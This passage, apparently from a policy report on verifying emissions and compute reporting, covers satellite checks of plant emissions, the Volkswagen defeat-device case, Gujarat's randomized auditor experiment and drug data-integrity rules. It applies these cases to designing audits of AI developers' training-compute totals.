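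Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, used this approach on coal-fired plants in four provinces. China had set tighter limits on sulphur dioxide, which plants had to meet by July 2014. After that deadline, the concentrations that the plants' monitors reported fell by 13.9 percent, while the satellite readings fell on average only about half as much.

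That gap alone doesn't show that the plants cheated. A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in the air above a place, including emissions from factories and household stoves. If a power plant produces half of it and cuts its emissions by 14 percent, the total falls by only 7 percent. Karplus and colleagues also found a more suspicious pattern. The monitor and satellite readings matched less closely where standards had tightened most, and plants there had the strongest reason to report low figures. But other sources may also have contributed more of the pollution in those places, so the pattern is a reason to inspect particular plants, not proof that they cheated.

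*Evolution of SO2 and NOx Emissions from Several Large Combustion Plants* compares the emissions that European plants reported between 2005 and 2015 with satellite readings of the air above them. Two Polish plants reported clear falls in sulphur dioxide, but the satellite readings showed no trend at either. The study points to pollution from other sources and the time of day when the satellite passes over, and does not treat the difference as evidence of false reporting.

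Satellite data can also support official figures. *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals* (de Foy, Lu and Streets, 2016) studied 18 heavily polluted areas of China over 11 years, adjusting for weather, season and day of the week. Nitrogen dioxide rose until about 2011 and then fell sharply, in good agreement with the government's annual inventories, which ran to 2014. But a national inventory can be about right even if some plants report false figures, because their errors may be small relative to the total. The agreement is therefore little evidence that any one plant's monitor is accurate.

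### Does outside assurance change carbon totals?

Many companies publish greenhouse-gas totals for their whole business, often voluntarily, and some pay an outside firm to check them. Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon studied such companies using data from 2016 to 2021 on 30,000 of the world's largest. Baskin reports in *Companies that submit to an audit see their emissions rise* that companies with outside assurance initially had emissions 13.5 percent higher than those without, and 9.5 percent higher relative to the size of the business. Their total emissions then fell by 7.5 percent a year.

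Auditors may have found emissions that the companies had missed. Berg says that even "good players" discover that their emissions are higher than they had thought. But the companies chose to be audited, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. Heavy polluters might hire auditors because their investors press them to, in which case their totals would have been higher without an audit. Companies that already planned to cut emissions might also be more willing to be audited, which would explain the later fall. MIT Sloan's *Without the use of third-party auditors in carbon reporting, companies report lower* (2024), which puts the initial difference at 13.7 percent, describes the link between audits and later cuts as a correlation. It also says that the researchers used machine-learning models to fill in some of the data.

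Gipper, Sequeira and Shi tried to measure accuracy more directly. They predicted each company's emissions from its industry and level of production, then compared the reported figure with the prediction. Gelfand (2024), in *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators' Attention*, reports that assurance improved the quality of the figures by 26 to 34 percent on this measure. The figures covered emissions from a company's own operations and from producing the energy it buys. More thorough checks had a larger effect.

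Because this test relies on predictions rather than measurements, an unusually clean factory would look inaccurate even if its figures were perfect, and an auditor who nudged every client towards the industry average would appear to make their figures more accurate. Two other findings are harder to dismiss. Some companies revised their past totals after an audit, which differences between companies can't explain. In data from 42 other countries, the improvement was larger where assurance was compulsory, as in France, Italy and Spain, so the result doesn't depend entirely on firms that volunteered.

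An auditor who checks every figure may still miss emissions that the reporting rules leave out. In *Emissions Omissions*, Yona points out that California excludes wildfires from the inventory it uses to track its climate targets. People and their infrastructure start most of these fires, and over two decades the fires emitted about as much per year, on average, as all the state's diesel vehicles. Yona also cites scientific estimates that global emissions are at least 30 percent higher than governments count. Better instruments would not close that gap, because governments have decided not to count some sources.

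### Filling gaps in a training log

The missing-data rule could apply to the invented training run of 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP, which lasted 65 days at 40 percent utilisation. Suppose the log of utilisation is blank for a tenth of the 1,560 hours. The developer would probably fill the gap with its usual 40 percent, which leaves the total unchanged. A regulator who copied the harshest tier of Part 75 would make it assume that the chips ran at full speed during those hours:

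reported compute = 3.6×10²⁵ × (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.0) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 4.1×10²⁵ FLOP

The 156 missing hours would raise the total by 15 percent. Part 75 itself is less strict when a record is 90 percent complete, and for a gap of more than 8 hours it would normally use the 95th percentile of past readings. If that percentile were 45 percent utilisation, the total would rise only to 3.64×10²⁵, which rounds to the original figure. Utilisation probably varies too little during a steady run for the milder tiers to raise the total much, so a regulator who wanted complete logs would need the harsher assumption.

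Even then, it would matter mainly to developers near a threshold. A power plant needs another allowance for every extra ton, whereas the invented model's developer has the same legal duties at 4.1×10²⁵ FLOP as at 3.6×10²⁵. But if a run used 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP and the same tenth of its log were missing, it would be counted as 1.09×10²⁵, and its developer would have to notify the European Commission solely because of poor record-keeping. The regulator would still need a reliable count of the hours the chips ran, because if a developer left an entire run out of its log, the log would show no gap to fill.

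## How did Volkswagen pass its tests?

A power plant's monitor measures its emissions every hour, but cars have no device that reports their emissions to the government. Carmakers instead test a few vehicles in a laboratory, and those results have to represent every car of the same design. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen (VW) sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the laboratory test and switched the full emission controls on only during the test. Such software is called a defeat device, a component or program that weakens emission controls outside test conditions. The software let the cars exceed the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog.

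### How a car gets its certificate

A carmaker needs a certificate of conformity from EPA to sell a model in the United States. To get one, it tests vehicles on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive at speed while standing still. EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) lists five standard test cycles, which simulate city driving, rural driving, aggressive driving, driving on a hot day with the air conditioner on, and driving on a cold day. EPA publishes each cycle in detail. In the city cycle, the driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds for 1,874 seconds while bags collect the exhaust. Because every laboratory uses the same pattern, EPA can repeat a carmaker's test and compare the results.

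The application must also disclose every feature that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls in response. Many of these features are legal. For example, one might briefly reduce the controls to protect the engine. A feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without a legal excuse is a defeat device, though EPA accepts that some defeat devices result from poor design rather than an intention to cheat.

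For each application for approval, a VW representative signed a statement that, to the best of the company's "information and belief", the emission controls would not create an unreasonable risk to public health. The U.S. Department of Justice reproduces the statement in a plea agreement with one of VW's suppliers. EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which certifies cars for that state, relied on these applications when they approved the cars.

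EPA retests some vehicles before it grants the certificate, choosing them at random or because they seem risky. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must test privately owned ones at around 10,000 and 50,000 miles. EPA also tests a few dozen each year.

### How the software recognised a test

VW's engineers began designing the engine in 2006, when much stricter NOx limits were about to take effect. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not meet the limits with an engine that would attract enough American customers, and decided to cheat. Reducing NOx in diesel exhaust uses more fuel and can shorten the life of parts. Some systems also use urea, which the owner has to top up.

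IAV, a Berlin engineering company half owned by VW, helped write the software. Engineers from both companies called it the "acoustic function", among other names, and took cars on test drives in California to check that it worked.

The software compared what the car was doing with the published test cycles. Its inputs included steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure, according to EPA's notice to the company, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. On a dynamometer, the wheels turn quickly while the steering wheel stays almost still, which rarely happens for long on a road. The speed also follows a known pattern from the start of the test.

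When the readings matched a test, the car ran in "dyno mode", with its emission controls fully on. Otherwise it ran in "street mode", which reduced the controls so much that NOx reached up to 40 times the standard.

Around 2012, parts began to fail in some cars. The engineers suspected the cars were spending too much time in dyno mode, which put more stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only after it recognised a test. They also activated a feature that read the angle of the steering wheel. VW sent these changes to existing cars as a software update and told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

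### Three cars on the road

The discovery began in Europe, where diesels that had passed their tests were emitting far more NOx on the road than in the tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, suspected that European tests were weaker than American ones. It wanted to show European lawmakers that the same kinds of car could run cleanly under stricter rules. On 7 November 2012, it asked for proposals to test diesels sold in the United States, and West Virginia University won the contract. Thiruvengadam recalls in *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* that the award was about $69,000.

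The university's engineers tested three cars between March and May 2013. They fitted each with a portable emissions measurement system, which analyses exhaust as the car drives, and took it along five routes through Californian cities, motorways and hills. They also checked the cars for fault codes and found none. CARB's laboratory tested the two VWs on a dynamometer. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results:

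| Car | NOx control | City test in the laboratory | NOx on the road, compared with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VW Jetta | Trap that stores NOx | 0.022 grams per km (pass) | 15 to 35 times |
| VW Passat | Urea injection | 0.016 grams per km (pass) | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Urea injection | Not tested at CARB's laboratory | At or below, except about 10 times on the hill route |

The standard was about 0.043 grams per kilometre, so both VWs passed easily in the laboratory. The road tests should have been easier in one respect, because the cars started warm and a diesel normally emits more NOx when it starts cold. The Passat also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, averaging six times the standard but staying within it on flat stretches with the cruise control on.

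These results showed a discrepancy that someone needed to explain, but they did not prove that VW had cheated. The BMW also exceeded the standard in the hills, and Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about any vehicles beyond the three they tested. They accused no manufacturer in their final report, dated 15 May 2014. Thiruvengadam, who worked on the tests, says that the university never found a defeat device and could not have identified one from three cars.

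VW spent more than a year explaining the results away. In an internal email, Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's environmental office in Michigan, wrote, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." In test results and presentations given to CARB and the EPA, VW blamed innocent technical faults. In December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall, which it said would fix a software problem.

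After the recall, CARB continued to investigate with EPA, testing cars itself and asking VW increasingly specific questions. On 3 September 2015, VW admitted to both agencies that the cars contained a defeat device. EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September, and CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* put the number of cars at roughly 482,000.

The agencies then turned to VW's 3.0-litre diesels, which CARB (2015) examined with new screening tests as well as the standard cycles. A second notice, on 2 November, alleged that these cars emitted up to nine times the permitted NOx in model years 2014 to 2016. Less than three weeks later, VW told EPA that every 3.0-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009 had a defeat device, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. That brought the total to about 590,000 cars.

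### Why routine testing missed it

EPA gave its inspector general three reasons for not catching VW earlier. Diesels were a very small part of the car market and did not seem to deserve extra scrutiny. VW had not disclosed the software, although the rules required it to. And EPA relied entirely on the standard test cycles to confirm carmakers' results.

The third reason matters most. Tests of cars in use can show whether emission controls wear out, but a car with VW's software switched its controls back on for any test it recognised. Running more tests on the same standard cycles would therefore not have exposed the software. Suppose instead that each test of an affected car had a 1 in 20 chance of using a cycle that the software did not recognise. The chance that at least one of fifty tests would expose the car is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

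The second reason is weaker. A company that installs a defeat device on purpose has no reason to list it on a form. Yet requiring disclosure was one of EPA's main responses to earlier cases. In 1974 it found that VW had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled with the government for more than $1 billion over software that let trucks pass the test and then emit up to three times the NOx limit on the motorway. That year, after cases against Ford and Honda as well, EPA told manufacturers to disclose and justify every such feature. Over the years it also expanded its testing from one cycle to five to cover more kinds of driving, but carmakers knew all five in advance.

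Outside experts told the inspector general that there had been no clear signs of fraud by VW. They had also assumed that carmakers would be deterred from cheating by the heavy American penalties and the threat to their reputations.

European regulators also missed the software, which VW had reportedly installed in 11 million vehicles worldwide. Yacobucci points out that the EU relied more on government testing before sale, and less on manufacturers' own reports, than the United States did. European rules also had no equivalent of the American programme for testing cars already on the road. Who ran the test made little difference, because neither system routinely tested cars in ways the software was not designed to recognise.

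### Penalties

VW pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Earlier settlements of $14.7 billion for the 2.0-litre cars and $1 billion for the 3.0-litre ones covered the cars and the environmental damage. IAV agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*. In January 2017 a federal grand jury also indicted six VW executives and employees, including Schmidt.

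The four American sums add up to $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars. That is probably more than VW could have saved on any one car. But a company that thought it had a 5 percent chance of getting caught would have expected to lose about $1,700 per car, and it might have accepted that loss to sell a diesel that used less fuel and needed fewer repairs. VW sold the cars for about seven years before it admitted what it had done, and the evidence that led to the admission came from a study with a different purpose.

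### Tests that carmakers can't predict

A week after the first notice of violation, EPA told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under any driving pattern and conditions a driver could reasonably encounter. To look for defeat devices, it now uses what it calls special testing, in which staff vary the standard cycles, run new ones and measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. CARB introduced similar tests for diesels. VW's settlement requires it to test its cars on the road with the type of equipment that exposed them.

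Europe had begun to change its rules before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesels and reported that an EU working group was preparing to add road tests to the approval process. The new procedure, called Real Driving Emissions, took effect in stages from 2017.

The American tests soon found other cases. In January 2017, EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of installing an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 trucks. West Virginia University tested the same two models. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder found in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* that model year 2015 Jeeps emitted four to eight times the NOx standard on urban and rural roads, and that the Rams reached about 25 times the standard on the motorway.

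Other measurements suggest that the problem extended well beyond VW. Across 11 large vehicle markets, cars and other light diesels that had passed their laboratory tests emitted on average 2.3 times the NOx limit on the road, according to the ICCT. In a later review of European diesels built before road testing began, the ICCT found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77 to 100 percent of tests and vehicle averages. The ICCT set that threshold itself, based on how engines should behave and on data from other vehicles, so exceeding it is a reason to inspect the software but does not prove fraud. Both findings concern vehicles certified under the old tests, so they show the scale of the problem before the reforms but provide little evidence of how much the reforms have reduced it.

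EPA's inspector general concluded in 2018 that the agency's controls now gave reasonable assurance of detecting fraud. The outside experts it interviewed agreed that special testing was the key control. But the inspector general's evidence consists largely of cases the new tests caught, and nobody can count the defeat devices they missed. The inspector general also found that the programme had no comprehensive measures of its success.

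Portable tests may also become predictable. In the 2013 study, each VW carried about 300 kilograms of extra weight. A future defeat device might detect that weight, or a driving route that the rules describe too precisely.

### What a predictable test measures

The VW case suggests that a predictable test measures how a firm behaves during that test. VW's laboratory results were genuine, and they also showed that the cars could meet the standard. The error was to treat those results as evidence that the cars met it in traffic, where doing so cost the company money.

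A predictable test is therefore still useful when a firm can't easily change its behaviour for the test, or gains nothing by doing so. The BMW faced the same published cycles as the VWs and mostly stayed within the standard on the road. Standard cycles also let EPA compare cars fairly, since emissions from two cars driven over different hills may differ because of the hills. If EPA had replaced these cycles entirely with surprise road tests, it would have been harder to define a failure.

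Using both kinds of test avoids much of this difficulty. The published test sets the limit, and a large gap between its results and those of a surprise test prompts an investigation. The same reasoning supports random back-checks of pollution auditors and unannounced inspections of drug factories. These checks work only if someone pursues the discrepancies. West Virginia University had its readings by May 2013, but regulators had to run their own tests and question Volkswagen before it admitted the cheating in September 2015.

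### Choosing which compute logs to audit

An AI developer could mislead an auditor without a defeat device if the auditor always came in January and looked only at the largest cluster of chips. Suppose the developer has four clusters. It trains a model on the largest, using 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP, then spends eight weeks fine-tuning it on a smaller one, using another 10²⁴. At the chip speed in the earlier example, the fine-tuning needs only about 520 chips. The total of 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU threshold, but the developer reports only the 9.5×10²⁴. If it can choose which logs to show, it shows those from the largest cluster, which the auditor finds accurate.

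Now suppose the auditor chooses which logs to check. Four clusters running for a year produce 208 weekly logs, of which eight record the fine-tuning. If the auditor draws 20 at random, the chance of including at least one of the eight is 56 percent. With 40 logs, it rises to 82 percent.

The auditor has one advantage over EPA. A car can change its behaviour when a test starts, but the developer has already done the work by the time the auditor picks a week to check. The developer could still rewrite that week's logs, so it should hand over copies of the logs for all 208 weeks before the auditor picks. Even with unaltered logs, the auditor would not catch a developer that passed the fine-tuning off as a failed experiment, which EU rules let it leave out.

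## What changes when firms do not choose their auditor?

An auditor who can choose any week's logs to inspect may still prefer not to find the missing fine-tuning run, because the developer can hire someone else next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. For two years, about half of 473 industrial plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central pool, while the rest kept hiring their own. At the time, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor.

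### An audit that cost less than the tests

In 1995 farmers sued the Gujarat government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering heavily polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and wastewater pollution, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

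The court had included some safeguards. Audit teams had to have technical qualifications and renew their certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But the plant still chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

Judging by their fees, many auditors were probably skipping the tests. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants that hired their own auditors paid 24,000 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board did not trust the reports and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the board ignored them, but lost.

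### How the experiment worked

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board and chose 233 plants at random for the new system, leaving 240 under the old one. Each of the 233 had to use an auditor assigned to it at random. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from the central pool, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit.

Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks on a random fifth of the auditors' plant readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

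Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors beforehand. This let Duflo and colleagues compare the reports from both systems with an outside measurement. The colleges' samples came from the same chimneys and outlets that the auditors had reported on, unlike satellite readings.

### What the auditors had been reporting

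Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings were within the legal limit, but in the back-checks the figure was 56 percent. About 29 percent of the auditors' readings therefore falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

Many of the false readings were just under the limit. The table shows how many readings of dust from boiler chimneys fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

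| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires its own auditor | 73 percent | 19 percent |
| Auditor assigned at random | 39 percent | 14 percent |

At plants that hired their own auditors, 59 percent of the back-checks were over the limit. If the auditors' readings had bunched below the limit because plants cleaned up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have bunched there too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, so some auditors had probably measured nothing and written down a number that would attract no attention.

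### Reports from assigned auditors

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to roughly 5 percent. But as the table shows, assigned auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the back-checks did.

Audit firms volunteered for the new system, so the more honest ones might have been more likely to join. In that case the improvement would be weak evidence that the rules worked. But 9 of the 42 audit firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' readings under the two systems, the readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants the firm had been assigned than at plants that had hired it.

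That comparison rules out differences between audit firms as the explanation. It also makes it unlikely that the higher fees worked by paying for better staff or equipment, since a firm could have used those at all its plants. Comparing each reading with its back-check gives weaker evidence, because far fewer readings had one. That estimate is in the same direction, but it is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

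### Less pollution at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how spread out the readings are). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, Duflo and colleagues' research network, describes this as a 28 percent cut. Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

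The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly far above it. This is probably because the board rarely imposed serious penalties for smaller violations. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases. For plants above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. Only the dirtiest plants therefore had much to fear from an accurate report. If the board had ignored those plants too, better audits might not have reduced pollution at all.

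A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are real, because those plants had broken the rules before and their other samples also showed high pollution. They tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

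### What a false report has to cost

An auditor can weigh the gain from a false report against the likely penalty, just as a firm can. The gain, *g*, might be a bribe, future business from a grateful client or the cost of tests that nobody carried out. If one report in five gets a back-check that always exposes a false one, the loss when caught, *L*, deters the auditor only if:

L ÷ 5 > g, or L > 5g

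Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing an audit properly cost the auditor about 26,000 rupees more than faking it. To deter faking, the loss when caught would have to exceed 130,000 rupees. The difference between the highest and lowest pay bands was 17,500 rupees per audit, less than the auditor saved by faking the work.

The rest of the deterrent had to come from the fear of losing future work, and honest work was not very profitable. At a fee of 45,000 rupees, an auditor made a profit of about 5,000 on a typical textile plant. It would take 26 such audits to make 130,000, and the rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year. A higher fee can therefore make back-checks more effective, because an auditor who earns almost nothing from honest work has little to lose from a ban. The auditors behaved better than these figures would lead one to expect, perhaps because an auditor who was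 struck off would also lose its easier work under the old system.

### One package in one state

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the assigned auditors got all four together. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. Plants would still look for auditors known to be lenient if assignment were not random. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the tests would have good reason to skip them.

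There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution levels that assigned auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, while the levels reported under the old system did not. But every assigned auditor got the new pay at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump. A recent back-check also seems to have made audit firms more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised someone might check them there too.

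The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer one the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder that day, much as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. The method also requires a measurement that can be repeated. A factory still produces wastewater ten days after an audit, but a finished training run leaves only its records.

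### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's agreement, which came in 2015. 3ie dates the reform to 23 January 2015. According to J-PAL, the board's software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

As of 2019, Gujarat had not adopted the back-checks. Officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves instead of paying colleges to repeat the measurements on site. No official explained why, but 3ie suggests that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors may have been the obstacle. Gujarat was therefore assigning auditors without back-checks, a combination the experiment never tested. Under this arrangement, a plant can still pay its assigned auditor on the side, with less risk that anyone will notice.

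Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but did not adopt them. Neither had a system of third-party auditors to reform.

The national government has since gone further with its Environment Audit Rules, issued on 29 August 2025, which provide for the random assignment of registered auditors, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains that a designated agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance. The agency could use back-checks to do this. On 30 December 2025, however, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still announcing which bidders were eligible to become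 the agency. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Carbon offsets and credit ratings

Carbon offsets have the same conflict of interest. A company that wants to offset its emissions pays for a project elsewhere, such as protecting a forest, and receives credits for the carbon the project is supposed to save. The project's developer hires an auditor to confirm the savings. Giles and Coglianese (2025) write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that more than 80 percent of issued credits might not represent real reductions.

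Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) examined 95 projects on Verra, the largest voluntary registry, that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits significantly. Of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024, 64 percent had approved at least one of these projects, so replacing a few bad auditors would not solve the problem. But the figure doesn't show how often auditors get it wrong, because an auditor who has approved hundreds of projects could easily have approved one bad one, even with careful work.

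It is also unclear whether random assignment would help as much as it did in Gujarat. A carbon credit is worthless if the forest would have survived without the money, and nobody can measure what would have happened. A second auditor could only give another opinion on the developer's assumptions, which makes it much harder to prove that the first auditor was dishonest. Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets* reports an objection that much of the market now uses ratings of a project's risk instead of relying on an auditor's yes or no. Ratings may give buyers more information, but raters have to judge the same assumptions.

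Who pays can also affect ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared the credit ratings two agencies gave the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Concern for reputation can counter this influence, and even in Gujarat there was some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

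### Who could pay for audits of AI developers?

From 2028, large AI developers in Illinois will have to hire and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to this arrangement but don't recommend any of them, because there is still little evidence on how well they work. Each has a drawback when the audited record is a compute total.

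| Who pays the auditor | Main attraction | Drawback for a compute total |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they misjudge a risk | A total just over the threshold may be no riskier than one just under it |
| A fund run by a regulator | The developer can't withhold the fee | Officials need the expertise to appoint and supervise auditors |
| Business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors | They depend on the model working safely | They may not care which legal duties apply to its developer |
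| A levy on the whole industry | No single developer controls the money | An industry body that ran it might go easy on its members |

These can also be combined. For compute totals, a levy paid into a fund run by a regulator is probably the best fit, since the regulator needs an accurate total whether or not the model ever causes harm.

Changing who pays would not make auditors fully independent. AI developers now decide which outsiders can examine their unreleased models, and an evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may not be invited back, so an assigned auditor would need a legal right to see the logs. The auditor might also hope for other work from the developer. To address this, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes banning evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. It also proposes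 excluding anyone who owns shares in the company or has a close relative who does.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time at specialist organisations that evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Many of these organisations specialise further, in biological risks or deceptive models, for example, and an expert on viruses may not be suited to comparing chip logs with electricity bills. A regulator could therefore choose at random from a list of firms qualified for the job. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggests that public appointment could attract a wider range of skills but would probably add bureaucracy and delay.

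Confidentiality is a reason not to change auditors too often. Each new auditor lets more people learn how a developer trains its models, and some of them may need security clearance. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's books. Three-year assignments would limit how many people see the logs, and the developer still couldn't replace an auditor it disliked.

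The small number of developers makes back-checks harder to design. Suppose six developers are each audited once a year, and each audit has a one in five chance of a back-check. In about a quarter of years (0.8⁶ = 26 percent), there would be no back-checks. Checking part of every audit would be better, for example by having a second auditor recalculate the compute for a random fifth of each developer's weekly logs.

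A ban is also less credible when there are few auditors. If only four firms are qualified, banning one removes a quarter of the supply, and the auditors know that the regulator will hesitate to do it. Cutting an auditor's fee is easier. If the partial check catches a false total half the time, the auditor has to lose only a little more than twice what it gained to be deterred, compared with five times in Gujarat.

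## What makes a drug-quality record trustworthy?

A second auditor who recalculates a developer's compute from its weekly logs will get the right total only if the logs accurately record what the chips did. Drug inspectors have the same problem. By the time they visit a factory, its laboratory has already tested and released last year's tablets, so they judge that work mostly from the laboratory's records.

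Drug regulators look for data integrity, which the FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) defines as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data. (CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice, the minimum standard for making medicines.) Such data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). The acronym began in the 1990s as a memory aid for FDA inspectors, according to *The Evolution of ALCOA*.

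### The five original principles

An *attributable* record identifies the person who did the work. If five analysts share one login, the computer will show that someone changed a result but not who. The FDA accepts shared accounts that only allow people to view data, but a reviewer can't use one to sign off a result, because nobody could tell afterwards who had done the review.

*Legible* means that others can read the record, including any figure that someone later corrected. An analyst who crosses out a number with a single line leaves the old number visible. RAPS's *WHO Drafts Guideline on Data Integrity* mentions an FDA warning letter about batch records on which white-out covered some of the information.

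A *contemporaneous* record is made as the work is done. The FDA forbids an analyst to jot a sample's weight on a scrap of paper, copy it into the notebook at the end of the day and throw the scrap away, even if the copy is correct. Someone who copies figures later can also choose which ones to copy.

The instrument determines which record counts as the original. Some balances and pH meters print a slip as they measure, and the laboratory must keep that slip or a true copy. An infrared spectrometer, which identifies substances by the light they absorb, produces a file that the analyst can reprocess. A laboratory that prints the graph and deletes the file has lost the original, and the printout may omit the part of the spectrum where a contaminant would appear.

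An *accurate* record is correct. A spreadsheet that divides by the wrong sample weight gives a wrong result every time, even if the analyst types in the data carefully. The FDA therefore expects firms to check the calculations in each procedure as well as the software platform that runs them.

### The four additions

Regulators later extended the list to ALCOA+, which also requires records to be complete, consistent, enduring and available. The WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* uses this version, and so does a draft from PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between drug inspectorates. PIC/S considers the four additions implicit in the original five.

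A record is incomplete if a laboratory tests a batch twice and files only the pass. It is inconsistent if its entries can't all be true, such as when a test finished at 10:05 but the sample was weighed at 10:40 according to the balance log.

Records also have to survive and stay readable. RAPS describes another warning letter about a company that kept data on portable drives without passwords, so anyone who picked up a drive could have altered or erased the data. The FDA also requires more than a temporary backup against a computer crash. If a laboratory keeps its old files but scraps the only software that opens them, an inspector can no longer read them.

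### The rules behind the principles

US legal duties come mainly from 21 CFR 211, the federal manufacturing rules for finished medicines. Section 211.100 requires firms to document certain work "at the time of performance", and section 211.194 requires complete data from all tests. Section 211.68 requires backup data to be exact, complete and secure against alteration or loss.

US law treats a drug as adulterated if the firm's manufacturing methods or controls fall short of good practice. The FDA can therefore act against a batch because of its records, without showing that the tablets are defective. Its inspectors may read and copy electronic records, including emails that authorise a batch's release.

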